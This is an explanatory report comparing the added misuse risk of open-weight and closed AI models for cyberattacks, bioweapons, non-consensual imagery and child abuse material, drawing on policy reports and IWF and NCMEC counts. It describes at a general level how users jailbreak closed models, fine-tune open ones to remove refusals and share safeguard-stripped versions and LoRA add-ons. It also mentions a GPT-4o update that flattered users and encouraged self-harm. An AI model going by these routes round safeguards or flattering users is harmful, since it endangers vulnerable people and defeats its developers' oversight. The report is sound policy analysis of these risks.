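# How the Added Risk of Open-Weight AI Differs Between Kinds of Harm

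## Open and closed access to the same model

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models release them in two main ways. Some publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone can then download the model, change it and run it privately. Others keep the weights and offer the model only through a website, an app or a programming interface (API), where they can screen requests and close accounts. The dispute over publishing weights goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, smaller versions first, largely because it feared large amounts of disinformation. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI found no evidence of misuse during those months.

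Publishing a model's weights seems to add much risk for some harms and little for others. A blog post from late 2023, *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, called the evidence on biological and cyber risks overstated, but noted that people had already used open models to make vast amounts of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of real people made or shared without their consent. By autumn 2026, the argument centred on cyberattacks. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reported that the AI company Anthropic had called GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August, a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it. But Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wants the United States to develop more open models.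 Anthropic and Nvidia both have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that models of either kind run on.

### What the weights give a user

Lambert's Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) uses "open weights" to mean that anyone can download and run the trained model, and "open source" to mean that the training data and code are released as well. Few developers release all three. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data required by the standard definition of open source.

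The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than a hundred experts, describes several levels of closed access, from models that no outsider can use, to models available only through a single app, to models that answer requests over an API, to models that customers can fine-tune over an API. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset to change what it does, and it takes far less money, computing power and skill than training a model from scratch. A closed developer that offers fine-tuning still sees the data its customers send and can refuse to serve those customers.

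Many users of an open-weight model never download it. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish three places where such a model can run: the user's own machine, a rented general-purpose cloud server, and a dedicated hosting service such as Together or Amazon Bedrock, which runs the model and sells access to it. A hosting service knows which model each customer is using, and it can filter, log and ban much as a closed developer does. But it has to choose to, the original developer sees none of the traffic by default, and a customer whom one host refuses can try another or fetch the file. Hosting matters most for the largest models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that running and fine-tuning these takes substantial computing power and expertise, so that misuse of them is likeliest among well-resourced actors. (Z.ai, which has an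 interest in the matter, co-wrote that framework with Concordia AI, a safety organisation.)

Someone who holds the weights gains six abilities, or affordances, that a closed service can withhold:

- Removing safeguards. Users can simply leave out any filter that sits outside the model, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, observe. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo the model's own training to refuse.
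- Fine-tuning for a purpose, including purposes that no closed developer would accept, such as reproducing the likeness of a particular person.
- Running without logs. Nobody else sees the prompts or the outputs, so nobody can notice a pattern of abuse or trace an incident back to an account.
- Running without usage limits. A closed service can cap what each account does in an hour. With the weights in hand, only hardware and electricity set the pace.
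- Keeping a copy that nobody can recall. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its closed model GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It has no such option for its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.
- Sharing altered versions. One skilled person can strip a model of its safeguards and post the result for people who could not have done it themselves. Casper and colleagues report thousands of text models that users have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

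Much of the value of open models comes from these same differences. For example, a hospital may want to run a model without logs because its patients' records should not leave the building.

A closed service also does not always withhold what it could. Users get round refusals with specially worded prompts, a practice called jailbreaking, and researchers have removed the safeguards of closed models through the developers' own fine-tuning services. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that developers had strengthened their safeguards but that attackers still got past them at a high rate. The fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread online in early 2024 came from a closed model. The six affordances therefore set an upper limit on what closing a model can prevent. How close a service comes to that limit depends on whether its provider tries to recognise harmful requests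 and how well it succeeds.

### Marginal risk and its baselines

Most of the literature since 2023 measures the danger of open models as marginal risk, the risk they add beyond a stated baseline. Kapoor and colleagues define it as the increase in risk from intentional misuse relative to closed models or pre-existing technologies, such as web search. The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) based its report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) on this idea. The US AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline for developers, covers only the additional or novel risk a model brings, and tells developers to account for the tools malicious people already have.

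The added risk of an open model can depend on what it is compared with. If a new open model gives accurate facts about a dangerous pathogen that are also in an online encyclopaedia, it adds little risk beyond web search. It adds some risk compared with a closed model that refuses the question, but none compared with last year's open model, which answers just as well and is already on thousands of hard drives. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if the open model posed more of it than closed models, other technologies and the open models already in circulation. This standard is demanding, and the agency conceded that risks which meet it are difficult to assess on current evidence.

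In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI compared its open-weight model gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with its own closed model o3. It used a "helpful-only" version of o3, which does not refuse requests, to represent the most that an attacker might extract by jailbreaking the model or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. This is a defensible upper bound, but it assumes that o3's safeguards stop nobody. With those safeguards on, the closed baseline would have been lower and the open release would have looked riskier by comparison.

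Using earlier open models as the baseline also has a drawback, because each release raises the baseline for the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can add up to a substantial rise. NTIA made the related point that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one.

The gap is the extra harm to expect if a developer releases a given model with open weights instead of offering that same model only as a closed service. Holding the model fixed isolates the effect of openness from differences in capability. Mozilla puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones, so a downloaded model is both less guarded and less capable than the strongest closed model of the day. If the two are compared directly, the downloaded model's lower capability can hide the added risk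 from its weaker safeguards.

GLM-5.3 has been available both with closed access and with open weights. Tse and colleagues report that Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then opened wider access through an API, and finally published the full weights. The gap between open and closed access is whatever harm publishing the weights adds. Web search, older software and earlier open models still belong in this comparison because they exist whether or not Z.ai publishes the weights, and people turn to them when the closed service refuses a request.

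### The 2024 framework

Kapoor and colleagues tried to structure the debate with a six-step framework adapted from threat modelling in computer security. The 25 authors came from universities, companies and non-profit groups, including some that release open models, such as Meta and EleutherAI.

Spear phishing, the sending of fraudulent emails tailored to one recipient, shows how the steps work. The analyst first defines the threat by stating who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model. The second step is to assess the existing risk, which is how much spear phishing occurs without open models. The third is to assess the existing defences, which include the filters in email services and operating systems. In the fourth step, the analyst looks for evidence that open models add to the risk. If the usual filters catch AI-written emails as readily as human-written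 ones, the added risk is small. The fifth step is to ask how easily defenders could adapt to any new risk, perhaps with tools built on open models. The sixth is to state the uncertainties and assumptions, for instance about how quickly models will improve or how much they will cost to run.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked one published study for each of seven kinds of misuse against the six steps and judged six of the seven incomplete. The studies most often fell short on step four. Those of spear phishing, malware, disinformation and biological weapons got no credit for it, while those of voice-cloning scams and NCII got partial credit. The disinformation study showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but not what it costs to distribute, which Kapoor and colleagues thought was likely the larger expense. The biological weapons study did not compare the model's answers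 with what a person could find online. The NCII study linked the growth of "undressing" services to open models without comparing those models with closed ones or with Photoshop.

Only the study of CSAM was complete. It measured the starting point, finding that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the material on forums that shared CSAM. It also traced most of the computer-generated material to Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image models.

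Kapoor and colleagues said that an incomplete study is not necessarily mistaken. They found that these studies did not, on their own, demonstrate an added risk, which does not mean the added risk was small. A study with nothing at step four is compatible with a large effect that nobody had measured, and there was little to measure for harms that had not yet happened.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* works through two cases and reaches opposite verdicts. It rates the marginal risk of open models as low for automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software. Attackers already had automated tools for this, and the paper reports no known evidence that malicious users had succeeded in using open models for it. It also argues that a closed service would probably prevent little misuse, because defenders routinely look for flaws in code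 and the provider cannot easily tell who is asking or why. When given the same faulty code, ChatGPT, which is closed, and Llama 2, which is open-weight, both found the flaw. Defenders could also run the same tools on their own systems before attackers did. The verdict assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence will not change dramatically as models improve. It covers only finding flaws, and the paper says that the creation of malware needs a separate analysis.

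The paper found considerable marginal risk for non-consensual intimate imagery. People had made such images for years with image editing and face-swapping, and a single Telegram bot had generated over 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020. But open image models added a new ability, because a user could fine-tune one to depict a specific person, and people with no skill could use that version once it was available. Developers of closed image models could put guardrails on them, whereas users of open models easily got round guardrails. The paper argued that there was no feasible way to stop the models themselves from spreading, since prominent ones ran on an iPhone or a MacBook, and that it was more practical to target the specially tuned versions and the images.

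The user has the same six affordances in both cases. The verdicts differ because a closed service could have blocked much of the NCII but little of the vulnerability detection, and because older tools were a good substitute for the model in vulnerability detection but a poor one in making NCII. Both verdicts date from February 2024, and the one on vulnerability detection is more likely to become outdated as AI improves, since it rests on an assumption about what better models would do. Even a complete analysis of this kind would not settle whether to release a model, as the paper acknowledges, because the framework does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover harms that nobody has thought of.

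### What the US government concluded

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of powerful models with widely available weights. The department's NTIA collected 332 public comments and published the report in July 2024. It concluded that the evidence was not sufficient to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence and stay ready to act, possibly by restricting access.

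NTIA's findings varied by type of harm, as did those of Kapoor and colleagues. NTIA wrote that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than information already on the internet, though future ones might. It called the marginal cyber risk unclear and likely to vary with the type of attack and the attacker's skill. It found that people were already making CSAM and NCII with open models, at little or no cost, and that closed providers could more easily prevent this.

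The clearest evidence of harm concerned models that the president's order did not cover. The order applied to general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (another word for weights), and in mid-2024 no open-weight image generator had as many as 10 billion. NTIA still discussed image generators, by extrapolation. For the large models that the order did cover, NTIA saw a timing problem. Researchers mostly study models that are already out, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model's weights might arrive only after its developer had published them, or after another developer had published the weights of a similar model.

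## What makes the gap large or small

Kapoor and colleagues reached opposite conclusions about intimate imagery and vulnerability detection because of how much of the misuse a closed service could block and how well people could manage without the model. The formula below combines these two factors. It is new to this report and deliberately crude, but it helps to explain why equally good filters can matter a great deal for one harm and hardly at all for another.

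### A formula for the gap

Suppose that someone sets out to cause a particular harm with a particular model, and count the whole effort, retries included, as one attempt. Four numbers describe it:

- q is the share of attempts that a closed service stops, whether by refusing, filtering or closing the account.
- u is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the person gets the model's help.
- s is the chance that it succeeds with the best substitute, such as web search, older software or an open model already in circulation.
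- f is the extra chance of success from fine-tuning that only someone holding the weights can do.

With closed access, a share 1 − q of the attempts gets past the filter and succeeds with chance u. The rest fall back on the substitute and succeed with chance s. The overall chance of success is therefore (1 − q)u + qs. With open access there is no filter to get past, and the chance is u + f. Subtracting one from the other gives:

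gap per attempt = q(u − s) + f

The difference u − s is the model's uplift. Because it is multiplied by q, even a perfect filter can prevent only the harm that people could not have done some other way. The gain f is not multiplied by q because users who get past a closed service's filter still cannot fine-tune the model as they like.

The numbers in this table are made up to show the arithmetic, and they estimate nothing.

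| | Sexual imagery of a real person | Published technical information |
|---|---|---|
| q, share stopped | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| u, chance with the model | 0.90 | 0.011 |
| s, chance with the substitute | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| f, gain from fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0 |
| Chance of success, closed access | 0.235 | 0.01005 |
| Chance of success, open access | 0.95 | 0.011 |
| Gap | 0.715 | 0.00095 |

Out of a thousand attempts, open release leads to 715 more successes with the imagery and about one more with the technical information. The gaps differ about 750-fold even though the filters are equally good. If the imagery filter stopped only half of all attempts, the imagery gap would fall to 400 per thousand. A perfect filter on technical information would raise that gap only from 0.95 to 1 per thousand.

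The four numbers also depend on who is making the attempt. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that developers should state who the attacker is before they test a model, and proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A trained specialist has a high s and may gain little from a model. A beginner has a low s, but u may also be low if the work needs hands-on experience. Beginners can still benefit from f by downloading a version that someone more skilled has altered.

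*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) contains the most similar published formula. It estimates risk by multiplying the number of attempts, the average chance of success and the damage from each success. In this model, a filter takes up the attacker's time. Someone who spends three weeks looking for a way round the refusals has three weeks less for everything else, and people differ in how long they will keep going. This is more realistic than assuming that a filter stops a fixed share of attempts, but it requires estimates of how the chance of success grows with time and how long attackers will persist. Clymer and colleagues call their own version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also compare a closed assistant with no assistant, and do not cover open weights.

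### What a filter can recognise

A filter can use only the prompts, the outputs and the account's history. Sometimes these are enough. Child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a service can refuse to produce it without knowing anything about the user. They help far less with phishing. *AI safety is not a model property*, an AI Snake Oil essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (who also co-wrote the 2024 framework), points out that a phishing email looks like any other email about an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the attachment or the linked page, and the model that writes the message isn't given either.

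Most misuse lies between the two, and in those cases q depends on how much legitimate work the provider is willing to turn away. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one request in 10,000 is malicious, and that a filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of a million requests, it flags 95 of the 100 malicious ones and about 10,000 innocent ones. Whether the provider will accept that many false flags depends on what the innocent requests are for.

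The essay first listed intimate imagery, for example, as something a model could recognise as harmful, then corrected this after a reader objected that a model has no way to determine whether the person in the picture consented. The only way to refuse all non-consensual images is to refuse all intimate images. Many developers do this because they lose little by it. They would lose far more if their models refused to write any emails, and refusing all questions about bioengineering would shut out biologists.

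*AI Snake Oil* concludes that most defences against misuse should sit outside the model, in tools such as spam scanners. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of its points but argues that safeguards in the model are sometimes the sensible choice. The two positions are close on imagery, because a correction to the first essay says that a developer who has decided to refuse requests for nudity can try to enforce this in the model, at least if the model is closed.

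Misuse is also harder to spot when a user can split it into harmless requests. AI Snake Oil gives the example of a propagandist who asks a model only for accurate summaries of news stories and adds the misleading context afterwards. A provider can detect some of this misuse by looking at the whole account, which may hold hundreds of requests, and by working back from an attack that has already happened. According to the essay, this is much easier than judging requests one at a time. But it often comes too late to prevent the first harm, and it works less well against someone who spreads the requests over several accounts or providers.

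The gap also depends on how many times people can retry. A filter that stops 95% of single tries stops a much smaller share of people who keep trying. If every try had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who made twenty would have a 64% chance of at least one success, so q would be 0.36. If the provider closed the account after three tries, and new accounts were hard to get, q would be about 0.86. Real tries are not independent, because people learn from their failures, and one person can find a jailbreak that works on almost any request and share it with everyone.

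Clymer and colleagues describe how a provider can make repeated attempts at misuse harder. Their hypothetical company checks identities, bans repeat offenders, updates its filters every day against newly found jailbreaks, pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys those on the black market that an amateur could afford. These measures work best against projects that take weeks and many requests, since each request is another chance to notice the user. In one simulation with example parameters, a universal jailbreak took three months to push the risk over the company's limit, which left time to fix the filter or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues concede that their argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests. A service has one chance to catch a single harmful image, so it helps that such an image is easy to recognise.

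### Steps outside the model

A bottleneck outside the model can keep u low even if the model's answers are excellent. When every step of an attempt must succeed, the chances of the steps multiply. This could produce the invented figures for published technical information. A person might have a 50% chance of finding correct information by searching the web and a 55% chance by asking the model. If the remaining steps, which take materials, skill and luck, succeed 2% of the time, s is 0.010 and u is 0.011. A model that always supplied the right information would raise u only to 0.020.

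If a model helped with the remaining steps and raised the chance of completing them from 2% to 20%, u would be 0.11 and the gap would be 0.095, a hundred times larger than before. In the imagery case, the model's output itself does the harm, so there is no comparable later step and u can be close to 1.

AI Snake Oil applied this reasoning to biological weapons, arguing that the information was already online and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the result. It acknowledged that AI might help with some of these steps. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, suggests that AI can now help more, with models up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, though such advice does not provide materials or hands-on practice.

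Forecasters seem to expect obstacles other than laboratory skill to remain. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that a future trial showing a fivefold uplift in laboratory skill would be associated with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their prediction is a judgement, not a measurement, but it is what one would expect if laboratory skill were one barrier among several.

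### How far q is the provider's choice

One could object, with good evidence, that q measures a company's effort and nothing about the harm. The AI Security Institute found a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary by the British technology trade body techUK, adds that the testers found universal jailbreaks for every system they tried, that some kinds of request were much better defended than others, and that more capable models did not necessarily have better safeguards. So the same kind of misuse can have a high q at one company and a low q at another.

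The kind of harm still limits how much a provider's effort can achieve. Even a careful provider cannot reliably pick out the fraudster among thousands of people writing ordinary emails, though it can easily refuse to produce some images that a careless provider might let through. The summary also notes that safeguards have progressed most in biological misuse, where companies have had a strong reason to invest. It makes sense to say that the harm sets the highest q a provider can reach without burdening its honest users too much, and that the provider decides how close to get.

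If the provider makes no effort to prevent misuse, closing the model achieves very little. With q at zero in the imagery example, the chance of success is 0.90 with closed access and 0.95 with open access, and the remaining gap of 0.05 comes from fine-tuning. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that closed releases are intrinsically safer. Anyone estimating the gap therefore has to specify which closed service they are using for comparison.

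### Deterrence and the number of attempts

The formula takes the number of attempts as given, and Clymer and colleagues likewise assume a fixed number each year. But a service that keeps logs may deter people from trying. AI Snake Oil suggested that the risk of suspension or prosecution might have this effect, but noted that developers had disclosed too little for anyone to judge how well their monitoring worked. The one exception it cited was a blog post about how Microsoft and OpenAI had detected and disrupted hacking groups.

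The effect of people avoiding the closed service depends on what they do next. Those who use the substitute are in the same position as people the service refused, and q can cover both groups. Only those who give up altogether change the total. Suppose that 200 of a thousand people would give up. In the imagery example, successes under closed access would fall from 235 to 188, and the gap would grow by about 7%, from 715 to 762. In the technical information example, successes would fall from about 10 to 8, and the gap would roughly triple, from about one success to three.

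Deterrence could therefore make the biggest proportional difference where filters achieve least, but it is also least plausible there. Someone who can find the same facts through an ordinary search has little reason to abandon a plan because a chatbot keeps records. Deterrence seems more plausible for opportunists, who act on impulse and have no easy alternative.

Availability can also increase the number of attempts. In a model of lone attackers, Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, assumes that among people with a science degree who are able to make a dangerous virus, the share who try in a given year doubles once AI can coach them through the work. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a blog post on the same threat, conjectures that early, well-publicised incidents could inspire imitators, as mass shootings have done. Both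 effects, like deterrence, would make the real gap larger than the formula suggests.

### Earlier open models as the substitute

The best substitute for a new model is often an earlier open one, which can greatly shrink the gap. Suppose last year's open image model, once fine-tuned, gives a 0.90 chance of success in the imagery example. Then s equals u, the filter on the new closed model protects nobody, and the gap falls from 0.715 to 0.05. The harm remains, but it now counts as part of the baseline.

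A developer deciding about one release therefore faces a different question from a government deciding about open release in general. If five open releases raise the chance of success from 0.20 to 0.95 in equal steps, each adds only 0.15, but together they add 0.75. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically check whether the cumulative trend has shifted the point at which a release becomes too risky. They also recommend the heaviest testing for releases that surpass the best closed models, and lighter checks for those well behind. This fits the formula, since a release can add more the further it is ahead of existing open models. An open release that matched the best closed models would advance open capability by the whole lag between open and closed models, which Casper and colleagues put at 6 to 12 months and Mozilla at about four.

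For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI fine-tuned its own open model, gpt-oss, for misuse to estimate the worst case. It did not do the same to the three Chinese open models it used for comparison, although attackers could have. The test therefore probably made those models look weaker than they were, and the added risk from gpt-oss look larger than it was.

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticised OpenAI's approach as resting on a moving target, with no outside oversight. It noted that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba had released open models of similar capability without publishing comparable evaluations. If OpenAI had kept its weights private, an open model of that strength would therefore have arrived only a few weeks later. This is a fair defence of OpenAI's decision, but every developer in the sequence can use the same argument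 to justify its own release.

### Rare catastrophes and countable harms

The added harm is the gap in probability multiplied by the number of attempts and by the harm done in each success. A gap of 0.00095 would be negligible for many harms, but with ten attempts a year at something that would kill a million people, it would add 9,500 expected deaths a year. If the gap were 0.715, a million attempts at making sexual images would add 715,000 images. Both harms matter, and no formula can determine how many images are equivalent to one death.

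Even a small rise in the chance of a biological attack can add many expected deaths, because a single attack could kill so many people. Righetti calculates that a certain level of AI help, with no safeguards, could raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. This estimate compares AI without safeguards to the present baseline, so it would equal the gap between open and closed access only if a closed service blocked all such help.

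*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* compares open release with closed models that have high-quality safeguards, and estimates that open release would cause perhaps 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation. The author expects it to raise the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the post says killed around 30 million people, by somewhat more than 0.1% a year. A rise of exactly 0.1% would account for 30,000 deaths a year, and much of the remainder presumably comes from the small chance of something far worse. The author still declines to campaign against such releases, because they expect open models to reduce larger dangers later by helping outside researchers study AI safety.

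These estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for annual deaths with AI help runs from 1,200 to 305,000, and experience will not narrow it soon. A decade without an attack is 98.5% likely if the annual chance is 0.15%, and still about 90% likely if it is 1.0%. Such a decade would therefore hardly help anyone tell which chance is right, even though one is almost seven times the other.

This creates a bias towards harms that people can count. Sexual images circulate on forums and apps where researchers can find them and sometimes trace them to a particular model. Even so, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that systematic data on the prevalence of AI-made intimate imagery, scams and blackmail are limited. Researchers cannot count catastrophes that have not happened, or frauds whose victims never learn that a machine wrote the message.

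Openness makes some harms even harder to detect. A closed provider may report the misuse it finds in its logs, but nobody can compile such a report for a model running on a criminal's own machine. Tse and colleagues also note that users can remove any markers meant to identify the output as AI-made. Counts of known incidents will therefore tend to overstate the share of text-based misuse that involves closed models. A lack of documented cases is much weaker evidence of a small gap for phishing emails than it would be for images posted in public.

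## Sexual imagery where closed services filter well

The invented figures for sexual imagery were based on four assumptions: a closed service stops nearly everyone, older tools work badly, the finished image causes harm without any further step, and fine-tuning helps a little more. The evidence supports most of these assumptions for closed services that try hard to filter. Some services hardly try, including "nudify" apps, which make people in photographs appear naked, and, for a time, xAI's Grok. Keeping a model closed protects few people if the service hardly filters.

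### The case for a large gap

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the easiest kind of misuse for a provider to recognise. The provider sees the prompt and any photograph that a user uploads for the model to alter, and can compare the photograph with databases of known abuse images. There is some evidence that providers notice such attempts. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) collects reports of child sexual exploitation from online companies and the public in the United States. According to its report *The Work Never Stops* (2026), NCMEC received more than 30,000 reports in 2025 of users who had tried to generate abuse material by uploading an image and typing a prompt. NCMEC cannot count the attempts that nobody noticed, so its figures do not show what share the filters stop.

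With images of adults, where a provider cannot judge consent, many services refuse sexual content altogether.

Until 2022, anyone whom a service refused would have had poor alternatives, which *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes. Editing a photograph by hand took time and experience. Software for swapping faces and removing clothes became more common from 2017, but the results were uneven. The image generators of the period often produced obviously artificial pictures, and even the most accessible ones took considerable expertise. People could already get crude fake nudes, for instance from the Telegram bot of 2020, but they mostly could not get a realistic picture of a particular person in a new scene without a lot of skill.

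*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) describes seven kinds of harm from AI-made CSAM. The most direct is to the real children it depicts, who include survivors of earlier abuse, children whose photographs are online, and children the offender knows. Offenders can also use fabricated images for blackmail, and police may spend time trying to identify a child who does not exist when they could be helping a real one.

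Other items on the list are less certain. Ó Ciardha and colleagues argue that synthetic material may draw people into offending or towards more extreme material. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to get it removed, makes a similar argument. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) cites a survey of 5,171 people in which 37% said they had sought contact with children after viewing abuse material. But the survey dates from 2021, before modern image generators, and it could not establish how many of these people would have sought contact anyway. The argument for a large gap is therefore strongest for pictures of identifiable people and weaker, though not absent, for pictures that show no real person.

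### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion in 2022

Two releases in 2022 came close to an experiment. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April and kept the model behind its own service. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1.0 in August and published the weights. Both models could turn a short written description into a roughly photorealistic picture. The table follows Kamachee and colleagues' account of the two releases.

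| | DALL-E 2 (closed) | Stable Diffusion 1.x (open) |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | OpenAI filtered out sexual images | Weakly curated web images, including pornography and some CSAM |
| Requests | A filter blocked explicit prompts and celebrities' names | No filter that the user could not avoid |
| Finished images | A filter checked for sexual content | A filter checked for sexual content, but users could switch it off |
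| Accounts | Users had to register, and OpenAI could suspend them | Nobody needed an account to run a downloaded copy |
| After release | OpenAI kept updating the system as problems appeared | Stability AI could not change copies already downloaded |

Researchers later got some sexual images past DALL-E 2's safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used the model at scale to make intimate images of particular people. Versions of Stable Diffusion 1.x became the main tools for making such images, at first mostly of celebrities. In September 2022, a month after Stable Diffusion's release, a new fine-tuning method let users teach an image model to depict a specific person from a handful of photographs, which made anyone with a few pictures on social media a possible target.

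The outcomes differed greatly, but the two companies had made different choices about training data as well as access. OpenAI had removed sexual images from its training data, and Stability AI could have done the same before it published any weights, as it did for a later version. Part of the difference in outcomes therefore comes from Stability AI's carelessness rather than from open release itself.

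The comparison is also limited evidence of how well OpenAI's filters worked. From August, people who wanted these images had little reason to try to get around a service's filters when they could download a model and switch its filter off. DALL-E 2 had only four months without that competition. The lack of known abuse suggests that its filters made it harder to misuse than the downloadable model, but it doesn't show how well they would have held up if determined people had had no alternative. The fake images of Taylor Swift in 2024 show that a closed model's filters can fail.

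### Small files that carry a likeness

IWF blames much of the spread of AI-made CSAM on a fine-tuning technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA also has many innocent uses, such as teaching an image model to draw in a particular style.

A model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers. Full fine-tuning can change every number in them, which takes a lot of computing power when the model is large. LoRA leaves the original tables alone and learns a correction to add to them:

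new table = W + BA

Here W is an original table, and B and A are two much smaller tables whose product is a correction the same size as W. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. If B has 1,000 rows and 10 columns, and A has 10 rows and 1,000 columns, together they hold only 20,000 numbers, or 2% as many. This restriction, called "low-rank", limits how complicated the correction can be. A correction this simple could not teach a model to draw people from scratch, but the model can already draw people using its original weights, and a small adjustment is often enough to add one face or one style.

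The result is a small file, separate from the model, that anyone with a copy of the same model can add to it. Users can switch between several such files for different purposes. In a working paper for the Council of the European Union, Europol (2026) notes that fine-tuning an entire modern image model would take specialised hardware that most of these offenders do not have. With LoRA, they can fine-tune a model on an ordinary home computer.

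The files are also easy to pass on to people who could not have made them. On one dark web forum in December 2025, IWF found 202 models for making abuse imagery. Some reproduced the likenesses of identified abuse victims, child actors, influencers and young sports stars. IWF had earlier found one offender sharing links to models of 128 victims. A survivor whom IWF calls Olivia, now in her twenties, was abused between the ages of three and eight. Offenders have trained add-ons on images of that abuse and offered them as free downloads, so strangers can make new images of her as a child.

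If a closed provider trained such a model by mistake, the altered version would stay on the provider's servers, where the provider could delete it. Add-ons for an open model are much harder to remove. The general-purpose model can remain on mainstream sites because many people use it lawfully, while the abusive add-on circulates separately. Kamachee and colleagues describe how in May 2025 Civitai, the leading site for sharing models specialised in sexual content, banned those designed to reproduce real people. The news site 404 Media called this a major blow to the makers of non-consensual pornography. But users soon archived more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to another site, Hugging Face, where some remained for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. The ban probably still made the models harder for casual users to find.

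### What the Internet Watch Foundation counted

In 2025 IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. About 65% of the AI-generated videos fell into the most serious of the three categories in British sentencing guidelines, against 43% of the other criminal videos IWF saw.

Despite the large jump in videos, the total rose by only 14%, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a two-year total of 15,036, which implies that analysts found about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them still images. The number of still images must then have fallen by about a third in 2025. IWF's analysts think that some offenders moved from pictures to video, although IWF does not record this. The number of images then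 rose again, and IWF (2026) found more AI-made abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the figures as 6,310 and 4,512.

IWF's counts depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public sends in, and a single report can contain many files. The 8,029 items came from 491 reports, about 16 per report, so a few busy forum threads could noticeably change the total. Reports with AI-made material rose by 154% in 2025, from 193 to 491, while items rose by 14%, and either figure could be quoted as that year's growth in AI-made abuse material.

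IWF also misses a lot of AI-made material because its analysts record an item as AI-made only if the source or the file's metadata indicates it. As the images become more realistic, more of them may be counted as photographs. Companies that report to NCMEC also miss much of this material. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, its staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while the companies had flagged only about 11,000. Neither organisation can see what people make on their own computers and never share, so the counts are likely to be least complete for open models.

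Other counts overstate the amount of AI-made abuse. NCMEC received 1.5 million reports with some link to generative AI in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024, but 1.1 million of them came from Amazon's AI services and contained nothing investigators could act on. According to a post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), Amazon sent 380,000 reports in the first half of the year because it had scanned the training data for its AI models and found matches with known abuse images of real victims. Amazon said none of the reports concerned AI-generated material.

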